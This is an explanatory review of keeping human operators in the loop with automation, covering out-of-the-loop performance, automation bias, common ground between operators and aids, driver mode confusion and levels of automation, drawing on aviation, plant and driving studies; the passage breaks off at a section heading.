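# Keeping human operators in the loop: design recommendations on common ground, coordination and calibrated trust

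## What does it mean to be in the loop, and why do people fall out of it?

Keeping a person in the loop means designing a partly automated task so that whoever is responsible for the result still follows what is happening and can step in before it is too late. The problem comes up wherever a machine takes over part of a job and leaves the rest to a person, as on flight decks, in power-station control rooms and in hospitals. Suppose a driver joins a motorway and switches on a system that steers within the lane and keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. She takes her foot off the pedal and lets the wheel turn by itself, and for twenty minutes nothing goes wrong. Then the van ahead changes lanes, revealing a stationary car. She has about six seconds to see it, work out whether the system will respond, and steer or brake if it will not.

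The driver is an operator, the person responsible for the outcome of a task that an automated system helps to perform. A pilot using an autopilot and a doctor reading a scan that software has marked are also operators. The system is a decision aid, meaning anything that informs, recommends or carries out choices for which an operator remains responsible. Her car has Level 2 driving automation on the scale the car industry uses, which comes from the engineering body SAE International. At this level, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, and the driver must supervise throughout.

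The "loop" comes from control theory, where it stands for the circuit of sensing a state, comparing it with a goal and acting on the difference. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, trace one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent for aircraft control, which describes planes that a computer could direct without the controller. The phrase then spread faster than any agreement about it. Some writers meant a driver with her hands off the wheel, others a driver with her mind elsewhere. Merat and colleagues were a working group of academics, officials and car-industry engineers from Europe, North America and Japan, and they found that even their own members disagreed on what the loop was. They settled on two criteria, physical control of the vehicle and monitoring of the situation:

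- In the loop: the driver controls the vehicle physically and monitors the situation.
- On the loop: the driver does not control the vehicle physically but does monitor the situation.
- Out of the loop: the driver does not monitor the situation, whether or not she has hold of the wheel.

A daydreaming driver is therefore out of the loop even in a car without automation. A Level 2 driver who follows all the manual's instructions is usually on the loop. Monitoring requires the driver to notice what matters, understand it and foresee how it will develop. This situation awareness, as researchers call it, includes awareness of what the automated system is doing. Merat and colleagues treat the three states as regions on a continuum. For example, a system that steers but lets the driver feel its corrections through the wheel keeps her partly in the loop.

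The physical criterion often doesn't apply outside driving, since a doctor, for example, has no steering wheel. A looser definition works for operators in general. An operator is in the loop when they follow the situation and can act on it in time, and falls out of it when they lose either that awareness or that ability. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the metaphor does more harm than good. They point out that it conflates a control loop, in which instructions travel back to the machine, with an information loop, as when a colleague keeps you in the loop about a project without expecting you to do anything. They object to people who advertise a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the human can see or stop. Their objection is fair, and it is a reason to keep both awareness and the ability to act in the definition.

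### How an operator drops out

People start to fall out of the loop when they have less to do. Merat and colleagues divide driving into three nested tasks: holding lane and distance (milliseconds to seconds), manoeuvres such as lane changes (seconds to minutes) and finding the route (minutes to hours). In manual driving, each task informs the others. A driver who is steering has to keep sampling the road near and far, and she feels the car's response through her hands and body. When a Level 2 system takes over holding lane and distance, she loses much of that sampling and physical feedback but still needs the information they provided.

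Monitoring then suffers. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The evidence from cars is less consistent. Merat and colleagues cite studies in which drivers' gaze strayed further from the road centre as automation increased. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. Some studies recorded a marked rise in glances away from the road, and some found no real difference in mental workload from manual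 driving.

An operator who monitors poorly understands the situation less well. Bainbridge describes how operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over a shift, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they formed predictions and partly made decisions, which raw readings cannot replace. An operator called back to the controls by an alarm has had no such preparation and acts on minimal information, and the motorway driver has only six seconds to prepare.

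Operators also lose skill, though more slowly. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and sets it oscillating around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long period watching an automatic controller may perform like a novice when it fails. He also cannot easily tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. Knowledge of the process fades without use too, since people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

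The last step is an intervention that comes late or goes wrong. In *Engaging with highly automated driving*, Louw, Merat and Jamson (2015) used a desktop simulator to test a situation very like the motorway scene. Sixteen drivers aged 19 to 26 followed a lead vehicle manually for 30 seconds. For the next minute they either kept driving, let the automation drive while they watched the road, or let it drive while they read aloud from a tablet. The lead vehicle then changed lane and revealed a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds away, and at the same moment the automation switched off with a beep. Nobody crashed, but after either kind of automated minute, drivers first steered significantly later than in manual driving and swerved harder, as measured by peak sideways acceleration.

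Drivers who had been watching the road were on the loop by Merat and colleagues' definition, yet one minute without steering still delayed them. The study was small, and its young drivers each faced much the same emergency repeatedly over 13 trials, so it gives little idea of how large the effect would be on a real road after an hour's driving. It also cannot show that later, harsher steering leads to crashes. Three years later, Merat and colleagues, including Louw, still wrote that the harm to drivers' ability to intervene was commonly suggested "but currently without concrete evidence".

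### Bainbridge's ironies, and the ways people misjudge an aid

Bainbridge argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable, and so try to remove them from the system, also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. When designers automate everything they can, the operator must do whatever they could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks for which nobody may have planned any support. Automating the easy parts of a job can also make the hard parts harder.

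She called these results ironies because they are the opposite of what one would expect. The sharpest concerns supervision. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can verify its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if the computer was installed because human judgement is inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the operator sees no trend until it is too late to save the process.

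She recommended alarms, displays of the target values, a short period of hands-on control in each shift or else simulator practice, and automatic systems that fail obviously. Where an operator must follow a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to use methods and a pace the operator could follow, even if that made it less efficient. She also thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

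The paper argues from scattered studies and tests nothing itself, but its argument has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded from case studies in three technical domains that reliability and speed had improved "but the ironies are still there". In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply the idea to their own profession, covering training, procedures and design as well as automation. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf give a modern example in *Considering human/machine interactions*, which offers guidance on assuring automated vehicles. Companies that test such vehicles use safety drivers to catch dangerous behaviour, and engineers then correct what the drivers catch, so the faults that remain will tend to be those that safety drivers are worst at catching.

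Operators can make two opposite errors with an aid, usually called misuse and disuse after Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is ignoring it or leaving it off when it would have helped. Abuse is the designer's error of automating a function without regard to its effect on the people who work with it, which is more or less Bainbridge's subject. In a single decision, overreliance means following an aid when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

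Disuse gets less attention than misuse, but Bainbridge gave two examples of operators who declined to rely on automation and who stayed in the loop but got little benefit from the machine. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present through the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. In a study she cited, computer advice made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

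### What the experiments found

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the idea in an experiment, reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored expert knowledge, and varied how much control people kept over the decisions. When the system failed and people had to continue without it, those with low situation awareness took longer to decide. People who had kept more control while the system worked lost less awareness.

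Endsley and Kiris judged the most likely cause of that result to be a shift from active to passive processing, in which people who only receive a decision do not work through the situation as they would if they were making it. Lapses of vigilance, complacency and poorer feedback were among the other possible causes. The distinction matters for design because better alarms might cure inattention, but if passivity is the cause, the operator has to keep making some of the decisions.

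Their experiment is one of 18 that Onnasch and colleagues combined in a 2014 meta-analysis. Every study compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when a system does more of the work at a given stage, or when it takes on a later stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and computed Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from −1 to +1. A positive value means that the measure rises with the degree of automation.

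| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the operator takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

In the meta-analysis, more automation was associated with better routine performance and worse recovery from failure. This was named the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee review from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, lists it under the same name among the field's general findings.

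The evidence is solid for the routine benefit but weaker for the cost in recovery, which is smaller and rests on nine experiments, five of which pointed to harm. The result for awareness is only just statistically significant. The ranking method also discards magnitudes, so a tau of −0.34 does not show how much slower or less accurate people became.

The figure that later writers rely on most comes from a subset of six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to selecting the action. In these experiments, the correlation with routine performance was +0.68 and with recovery −0.90, but only two of the six measured recovery. The recovery result agrees with Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since the operator stops choosing the action once the automation selects it.

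Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, do not believe the pattern carries over to skilled work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning examined those four alongside their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator, and found little sign of the trade-off. The degree of automation had no significant effect on any measure among the air traffic controllers. Among the nuclear operators, awareness improved as procedures became more automated, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the model may work for simple tasks that students learn in a few hours, but they object to using it to design safety-critical plant.

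Jamieson and Skraaning's table also has a gap, because only one of its five studies, the one with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown. The table therefore bears mostly on the routine half of the trade-off. Their later paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), reports a simulator study with expert operators and realistic control tasks, designed to test the model's predictions directly. They concluded that the trade-offs were absent. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, arguing that features of the simulation, the measures and the results were too weak to support that conclusion.

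The trade-off has reasonable support for novices on laboratory tasks but is unproven for trained professionals. Ordinary drivers are probably more like the students, since most have never been taught to supervise an automated system, but this is a guess because these 18 experiments barely cover them.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. The National Academies' committee concluded that these levels give operators better awareness than full automation, but that the gain is generally too small to resolve the trade-off. The meta-analysis also found no safe intermediate level, as each increase in automation seemed to add some risk to recovery.

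### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an aid's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It is harder to explain by inattention, which is the usual explanation for why people fall out of the loop. It produces errors of omission, in which the aid gives no warning and the operator misses the problem, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows the aid's wrong advice. Bloomfield and colleagues define automation bias by its result, which is that people do worse with the technology than they would have done without it. Their example is a driver who misses an obstacle because the system raised no alert, but who would have seen it in a car with no such system.

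Bloomfield and colleagues report a health informatics case study in which operators remained prone to errors induced by the automation even when they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions for use and said they did not trust the technology. This does not fit the common explanation of complacency, in which people trust the aid too much and stop looking. The evidence is a single case study, reported second-hand, from medicine rather than driving, and it does not establish the mechanism. Perhaps a prompt on a screen changes where people look, however reliable they think it is. If the finding holds, a manufacturer cannot solve the problem by telling users to stay alert and read the manual, and at least part of the remedy has to come from the design of the aid and the work around it.

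Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that operator and aid share and know they share. It should restore the operator's understanding of the situation, which passive supervision weakens. Coordination determines who proposes, who decides and who acts, and when. It should leave the operator enough of the work to be able to take over the rest. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do, both overall and in the case at hand. It should reduce both overreliance and underreliance.

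## What must an operator and an automated aid know about each other?

People who work together rely on unspoken, shared knowledge of who is doing which part, what they are trying to achieve, and how the others will probably react if something changes. Psychologists of language have studied how people build this common ground when they talk. Human-factors researchers have since used that work to specify what an automated aid should show its operator and what it should register about the operator.

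Clark and Brennan called this process grounding in *Grounding in Communication* (1991). On their account, a speaker presents an utterance, and her listener must then show whether he has understood it, perhaps by nodding, replying sensibly or asking what she meant. They move on once both believe he has understood well enough for their purposes. Friends chatting settle for a nod, while people negotiating a contract check the wording much more carefully.

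Clark's *Using Language* (1996) describes a ladder of four steps in responding to a message: attending to it, perceiving its content, understanding it and acting on it. Completing a higher step is good evidence that the listener completed the lower ones. If a controller tells a pilot to turn left and the aircraft turns left, the pilot has almost certainly heard the instruction. The reverse inference is unsafe. Sending a message does not show that anyone has read it, and turning on a dashboard warning light does not show that the driver saw it or knew what it meant.

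### From conversation to joint work

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended Clark's account of conversation to other kinds of work, using relay races, road traffic and football coaching as test cases. They define a joint activity as one in which people intend to work together and each person's actions depend on the others'. Two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms don't meet this definition.

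Joint activity depends on what Klein and colleagues call the basic compact, a usually unspoken agreement to do the extra work that coordination takes. In their example, Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he drives behind Alice, who lives near him. Alice has to give up some of her own aims, such as driving at her usual speed or taking a complicated short cut. Both have to watch for misunderstandings and correct them. Whoever wants to leave the convoy has to tell the other, or Alice may circle back to look for Bob after he has found his own way. A Level 2 driving system that switches off without a clear signal does not meet this last requirement, because the driver still thinks it is steering.

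Coordination depends on three things. Each party must be able to predict roughly what the other will do and how long it will take, which Klein and colleagues call interpredictability. Each must be able to redirect the other when conditions change. They also need common ground, which they draw from what they knew beforehand, what has happened since they started and what they can see of the current state of the work. The most useful common ground concerns roles, routines, skills and goals, as well as what Klein and colleagues call stance, such as a colleague's fatigue, workload and sense of time pressure.

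Common ground needs maintenance because each party sees different information and interprets it differently. They lose it on some matters while building it on others. Good teams agree on routines in advance, give each other reminders, brief anyone who missed an event and watch for signs that a colleague has misunderstood. Team members don't need to think alike, and differences in training can improve the work by forcing them to reconcile their views.

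Giving everyone the same screen does not ensure that they know what the others have noticed. Klein and colleagues describe a military exercise in which an important event appeared on a large map display that the whole staff could see. The brigade commander still radioed one of his staff to point it out, because he could not tell whether that person had noticed it. The display had shown everyone the information, but it had also removed the exchange in which one person tells another and gets a response.

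### How a breakdown unfolds

Teams lose common ground for many reasons, including having little experience working together, having access to different data, and failing to communicate. Klein and colleagues saw one pattern so often in the incidents they examined that they named it the fundamental common ground breakdown. One person wrongly believes that a colleague knows something. The colleague has no idea that he should know it, so he does not ask. The first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation and interprets the colleague's next actions based on that belief, until something happens that makes no sense.

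In a flight-simulator study with commercial pilots, researchers programmed a leak in one wing's fuel tank, and the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make one wing lighter and the aircraft harder to handle, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but he was managing to keep it level and assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

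The same thing can happen between a person and a machine. Klein and colleagues take their example from a simulator study by Sarter and Woods (2000), in which pilots prepared a descent using the automation that manages an airliner's flight path:

1. A controller clears the pilot to approach runway 24 Left and sets altitude limits for several points along the way. The pilot programs the limits into the automation.
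2. Equipment fails on the ground, and the controller switches the approach to runway 24 Right. The pilot enters the new runway and the automation accepts it. The software also deletes all the altitude limits, as its designers intended.
3. The pilot assumes that the limits are still in force. They have nothing to do with the choice of runway, and a human colleague would have gone on observing them.
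4. The automation issues no query or warning. The only sign of the deletion is that two indications disappear from the display.
5. The aircraft descends without regard to the limits unless the pilot notices and intervenes.

Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what the automation was doing. Another 12 noticed but could not recover before the aircraft broke the altitude limits, and only two caught the problem in time. The study was small and covered one type of cockpit system, so it cannot show how often this happens on real flights, but it does show that pilots may notice a problem too late to correct it. A prompt at step 2 asking whether to keep the altitude limits would probably have prevented most of the errors and would have added only a second or two.

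### Ten challenges, and three words for them

Klein and colleagues worked the theory up into requirements for automated aids. The best-known version is a short article by the same four authors and Robert Hoffman, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004). An aid that met all ten would:

1. keep to a basic compact, which includes signalling when it cannot carry on;
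2. maintain an adequate model of what the other participants intend and are doing;
3. behave predictably, and predict the behaviour of others;
4. accept direction;
5. make its own status and intentions obvious;
6. pick up and interpret the operator's signals;
7. take part in negotiating goals when the situation changes;
8. treat plans as provisional and open to revision by people;
9. help to direct attention to what matters;
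10. help to keep down the cost of coordinating.

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson and colleagues reduced what each party needs from the other to observability, predictability and directability. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other has registered about the task. Predictability means that each party acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it, and directability means that each can influence what the other does. For the driver on the motorway, the corresponding questions are whether her car has detected the stationary vehicle or only the van, whether it will brake, and whether she can make it brake if it won't.

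The fifth challenge, on status and intentions, is harder than it looks. Like Bainbridge, Klein and colleagues point out that automation can mask a developing fault, such as ice building up on one wing. A human pilot would remark that the aircraft was getting hard to control. An aid should likewise show when it is having difficulty or nearing the limit of its authority. The usual solution is an alarm that sounds when some value crosses a threshold, but a low threshold triggers it too often and a high one triggers it too late. Some designers have tried a sound that plays whenever the automation is active, but practitioners usually remove it because it is a nuisance. Klein and colleagues prefer the touch signals that Sarter's group designed. With these, operators could stay vaguely aware of what the automation was doing and attend only to changes that seemed unusual.

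Information about the operator is harder still for an aid to use. Flight controllers at the Johnson Space Center would listen to a colleague's radio channel before interrupting, to judge how busy the colleague was and whether the message could wait. When Klein and colleagues wrote, few aids could assess an operator's workload or aims in a similar way. Some researchers were trying to infer these from physiological measurements, but others, including Billings and Woods, doubted that the effort was worthwhile.

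Some of the ten also conflict with each other. An aid that adjusts to its operator becomes less predictable, and operators may hesitate to change their own habits if they can't tell how the aid will respond. People can limit this problem by setting explicit bounds on what the software may do, enforcing them from outside the software, and altering them as its competence becomes clearer. Coordination also takes time and effort, which go into waiting, explaining, changing course after work has begun, and working out which of several interacting parts caused a problem. An aid that confirmed every action would meet the demand for openness but be tiresome to use.

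### Fourteen heuristics for designers

Design teams need more specific guidance than ten challenges. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) offer fourteen heuristics, or rules of thumb, for designing a system or inspecting an existing one. They group the heuristics under five mental functions that a team has to perform.

| Function | Heuristics, in plain terms |
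|---|---|
| Detecting events | 1. Make signals easy to identify and tell apart. 2. Arrange data so that events form recognisable patterns. |
| Making sense of them | 3. Match the display to the complexity and uncertainty of the real situation. 4. Set data in the context of past values, expectations and related information. |
| Adapting | 5. Interject no more forcefully than necessary. 6. Let people take full control. 7. Let people vary how much they take part. |
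| Shifting perspective | 8. Show the overview and the details together. 9. Make it easy to move between views and combine them. |
| Coordinating | 10. Explain how the system generally turns data into outputs. 11. Explain the decision it is making now. 12. Make modes and mode changes clear. 13. Make behaviour predictable. 14. Show where the system's picture differs from the world. |

Under the sixth heuristic, Jalaeian and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to override it. Two aircraft crashed and 346 people died. The heuristic also covers a less visible loss of control, in which people can still override the automation but its output has already swayed their judgement.

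Heuristics 12 to 14 bear most directly on common ground. A mode is a state in which a system has a particular set of behaviours, goals and priorities, as a phone does in aeroplane mode. According to the twelfth heuristic, designers should show which mode the system is in, how it works in that mode, what its goals are and what would make it switch to another. The system should clearly signal a change of mode and always display the current one. The transition should not destabilise the system or trigger unintended behaviour. These measures matter because the same button or pedal can have different effects in different modes while the display looks much the same.

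The thirteenth heuristic is that operators should be able to tell roughly what the system will do in the next few moments. To do so, they need to see what data it is using, what data it will probably receive next and how it is likely to respond. They may also need to know how the system is changing over time. Without such cues, people can only react, and in fast work they may have no time to recover from a surprise. The display of altitude limits would not have met this heuristic, since nothing on it helped the pilots foresee that a change of runway would erase the limits.

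Heuristic 14 is the most demanding. An automated system can't reliably detect that its own picture of the world is wrong, so the display must let a person detect it, even when the software has registered no fault. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of an automated vehicle that may interpret a clear road as full of obstacles because its sensors are muddy. They distinguish such failures of the automation, which can also come from a software bug, poor calibration or an outdated algorithm, from odd patterns in the data that reflect a real change in the world. An operator who sees only the system's conclusion can't tell the two apart.

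They recommend showing the system's conclusion next to the information a person needs to judge it. This includes which of the available data the system has used, how its current priorities compare with the alternatives, and its model of the situation. A display that reads "obstacle ahead" gives the driver little information with which to check the warning, whereas a camera image with the supposed obstacle outlined might let her see the smear of mud. Context alone can be enough, as when a hospital heart rate alarm goes off for a marathon runner. Many marathon runners have a resting heart rate below the alarm threshold, and a nurse who can see the patient's normal rate next to the alarm will realise that the threshold doesn't suit this patient.

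The approach depends on the operator having some independent view of the world. A driver can look through the windscreen, but an operator in a process plant sees everything through instruments and may have only the readings that the automation also uses. If a shared sensor is wrong, both the operator and the automation will make the same error.

Jalaeian and colleagues developed the heuristics from a list of requirements that they and others had condensed from a review of 120 articles. Eight practitioners used that list to evaluate five designs, and the team revised it in response to their comments. Thirteen new practitioners, with one to 25 years' experience in human factors or design, then each evaluated two technologies. They rated how far each technology followed each heuristic, explained their scores and commented on the wording, and the team then revised the heuristics again.

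This procedure can show whether practitioners understand the heuristics and can apply them, but not whether a product designed with them keeps its operator better informed, because nobody compared such products with others. Jalaeian and colleagues say that the heuristics still need empirical evaluation in practice. The heuristics can also conflict when space is limited. A designer who put everything required by the twelfth on one screen would soon violate the first, which is to avoid burying important signals among others.

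### Mode confusion in cars

The evidence that drivers lack this kind of common ground is stronger than the evidence for any particular remedy. Mode confusion means mistaking which state the automation is in, and so who is doing what. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies of Level 2 systems, treats it as a significant problem. Novakazi and colleagues (2020) had drivers experience both partial and full automation, and only 10% correctly understood the modes and who was responsible for what in each. In Australia, Wilson and colleagues (2020, not the Wilson and colleagues who criticise the "loop") recorded several drivers who believed the car was still in automated mode after it had returned to manual control. The displays had often given unclear feedback about the change.

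According to the Department for Transport review, Landry and colleagues (2022) surveyed 838 Volvo drivers about the icons that show a car's state. Many struggled to tell a system that was available but switched off from one that was on but not currently intervening. New users misread the colours and symbols more often than experienced ones. The researchers also found that drivers sometimes switched the system off without realising it, by turning the wheel slightly or knocking the cruise-control stalk. A driver who did this and then misread the icons could be travelling at motorway speed with nobody steering.

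Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) asked a more precise question in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* They asked people to imagine that a partly automated car was controlling both speed and steering when the driver pressed a pedal or turned the wheel, and to say who would be in charge of each task afterwards. Their online survey, by coincidence, also had 838 respondents, but these were licensed drivers from the general public, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, and only some had used driving automation. Kim and colleagues compared the answers with the owner's manuals of cars from nine brands.

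| What the driver does | Expect the driver to control speed | Expect the driver to steer | What the nine cars do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 87.4% | 76.9% | All stop controlling speed; five stop steering |
| Turns the wheel | 46.1% | 93.9% | All keep controlling speed; five stop steering |
| Accelerates | 86.4% | 44.4% | About half stop controlling speed |

After the driver turned the wheel, respondents split almost evenly over who controlled the speed, although all nine cars behave the same way. Few chose "I don't know", from which Kim and colleagues infer that respondents were confident in their answers. A driver who steers around an obstacle and wrongly thinks she has taken over the whole car may not expect it to speed up again when the lane ahead clears. The opposite mistake is rarer but more dangerous. About one respondent in eight did not expect the driver to control speed after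 braking, and if a driver with that belief waited for the car to slow down further, the car would not brake.

Five of the nine cars stop steering when the driver brakes, and four continue. A driver who has correctly learned how one car behaves may therefore expect the wrong behavior from another. Kim and colleagues recommend consistent rules across manufacturers and clearer information about who is in control.

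The survey measured what people expect when they read a description, which may differ from what they do when they can feel the car respond. The question "who is mainly steering?" also has no clear answer for many lane-keeping systems, because they only assist the driver. But experience alone does not seem to solve the problem. The Department for Transport review cites two studies in which owners of Level 2 cars knew no more about their systems than people who had never owned or used one. One of the studies took all its questions from owner's manuals.

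Confusion about modes also overlaps with confusion about roles. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, from IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers, reports a survey of users of three partial automation systems. Although none of the three is self-driving, 53% of users of General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The institute's president thought that design and marketing might be adding to the misconception. The large gap between systems is consistent with that, though their buyers may also have differed to begin with.

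### Do language models check that they have understood?

Klein and colleagues used route planning to show what the machines of 2004 could not do. A website could find a traveller the fastest or shortest route, but not the least confusing one, because that depends on which roads and landmarks the traveller already knows. A chatbot built on a language model can ask the traveller which ones they know, though it may not do so.

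*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić et al., 2024) compared how often people and language models act to establish common ground, for example by asking for clarification or acknowledging what the other person said. Models wrote the next turn at various points in conversations between people. They used fewer of these acts than people did and tended to write as though common ground already existed. Training on people's preferences between alternative answers reduced the number further. One likely reason is that raters comparing two replies often prefer a full answer over a clarifying question.

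*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh et al., 2025) reports a similar result from logs of real conversations between people and chatbots. The models were a third as likely as people to initiate a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Grounding failures early in a conversation also predicted later breakdowns, much as the theory implies.

Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact ratios may no longer hold. The human rate also may not be the right target. Every question takes the user's time, and for a harmless request it may be quicker to guess and let the user correct the result. The case for asking first is much stronger when a model is about to do something for the user that is hard to undo, since the user may discover the misunderstanding only after the damage is done.

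### Does "teammate" mislead?

Some researchers reject the vocabulary of teamwork for people and software agents. Clancey (2004) argued that their interaction is too shallow to be called teamwork or collaboration, because the work matters to a human collaborator through projects of her own, while an agent has only a task and goals that somebody gave it. He preferred to call agents assistants. If common ground consists of beliefs that each party knows the other shares, a machine without beliefs can't have any.

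Klein and colleagues accept most of this. They say that no automation available at the time or in prospect could fully join the compact that people make with each other. The best they could imagine was something like a young child on the team, literal-minded and poor at anticipating. They keep the word "teamwork" because it helps designers think about what coordination needs and so build systems that surprise people less often. They also warn against copying human teams too closely, which they compare to insisting that aircraft flap their wings because birds do.

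*Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that people who collaborate are committed to the joint activity, respond to each other's intentions and actions, and are ready to help each other. If two flatmates agree that one will vacuum in the morning and the other will mop in the evening, and each then just does his part, Bratman calls it prepackaged cooperation. To collaborate, they would have to adjust to each other as they go. Cila asks only that agents have the core capabilities that make working together effective, not that they imitate everything human collaborators do. Imitation lets people apply expectations they already have, but it also has drawbacks.

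That answers Clancey's objection for design purposes. For an aid, "knowing" can mean that the software holds the information and uses it. Designers can ask whether a flight computer has stored the altitude limits, and whether the pilot has good evidence that it has, without settling whether the computer has beliefs.

The reply does less to address a worry about how operators interpret the word. Wilson and colleagues, who object to the metaphor of the loop, also see a risk that "collaboration" will lead people to treat AI systems as human. The runway case gives some support to this worry, because the pilots wrongly expected the automation to keep observing the altitude limits, as a colleague would have. Designers can use the idea of a teammate to list what an aid should provide, but telling operators that the machine is a teammate invites them to assume it already provides those things. Operators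 are better served by an accurate account of what the aid keeps track of and what it stops tracking, because they, rather than the aid, will usually have to repair common ground when it fails.

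## Who should propose, who should decide and who should act?

Fog closes an airport while an airliner is forty minutes away, and the crew must find somewhere else to land. An aid on the flight deck could list the airports within range, recommend one, or turn the aircraft towards one and notify the crew afterwards. Each arrangement saves the crew some work and gives them a different chance of catching a mistake. A crew who knew exactly what the aid was doing would still need to settle who proposes a plan, who decides on it and who carries it out.

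### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known way of describing these arrangements comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control remote undersea vehicles and mechanical arms. It ranked ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) reworded the list, and the table paraphrases that version.

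| Level | What the computer does | What a diversion aid would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing; the crew uses charts and the radio |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Lists every airport within range |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Turns once the captain presses "accept" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Turns after 30 seconds unless the captain cancels |
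| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Turns and announces the new destination |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked | Turns; the crew must query it to learn where they are going |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its program calls for it | Turns; the new destination may or may not appear |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the operator | Turns whatever the crew does |

Up to level 5, the aircraft keeps its course until the crew agrees to change it, but from level 6 upwards it turns unless someone stops it. Human-factors researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception.

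The ten levels mostly concern choosing and acting, and say little about the work that comes before a choice. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore gave a separate level to each of four stages, the same ones that the meta-analysis of 18 experiments later used. In the diversion aid they would look like this:

- Gathering information: the aid collects weather reports, runway closures and fuel readings.
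- Analysing it: the aid calculates how much fuel would remain at each airport and what the weather will be on arrival.
- Choosing: the aid ranks the airports or recommends one.
- Acting: the aid loads the new route into the autopilot and starts the turn.

Two aids that each recommend a single airport are both at level 4 for choosing, but they can differ greatly in how much the crew knows and how much work it has to do. If one collects the weather automatically and the other requires the crew to type it in, the second crew will have read every report and would probably notice a recommendation to land in a thunderstorm, but it will also have spent several busy minutes typing.

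Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the level of automation at each stage by first predicting its effect on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. For the diversion aid, these criteria favour a high level of automation for gathering and calculating, because a crew in descent has no time to read twenty weather reports. They favour a lower level for choosing, where an error would do more harm and the aid may lack relevant facts. The meta-analysis supports the same boundary between analysis and choice, but the evidence is limited.

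### What the levels leave out

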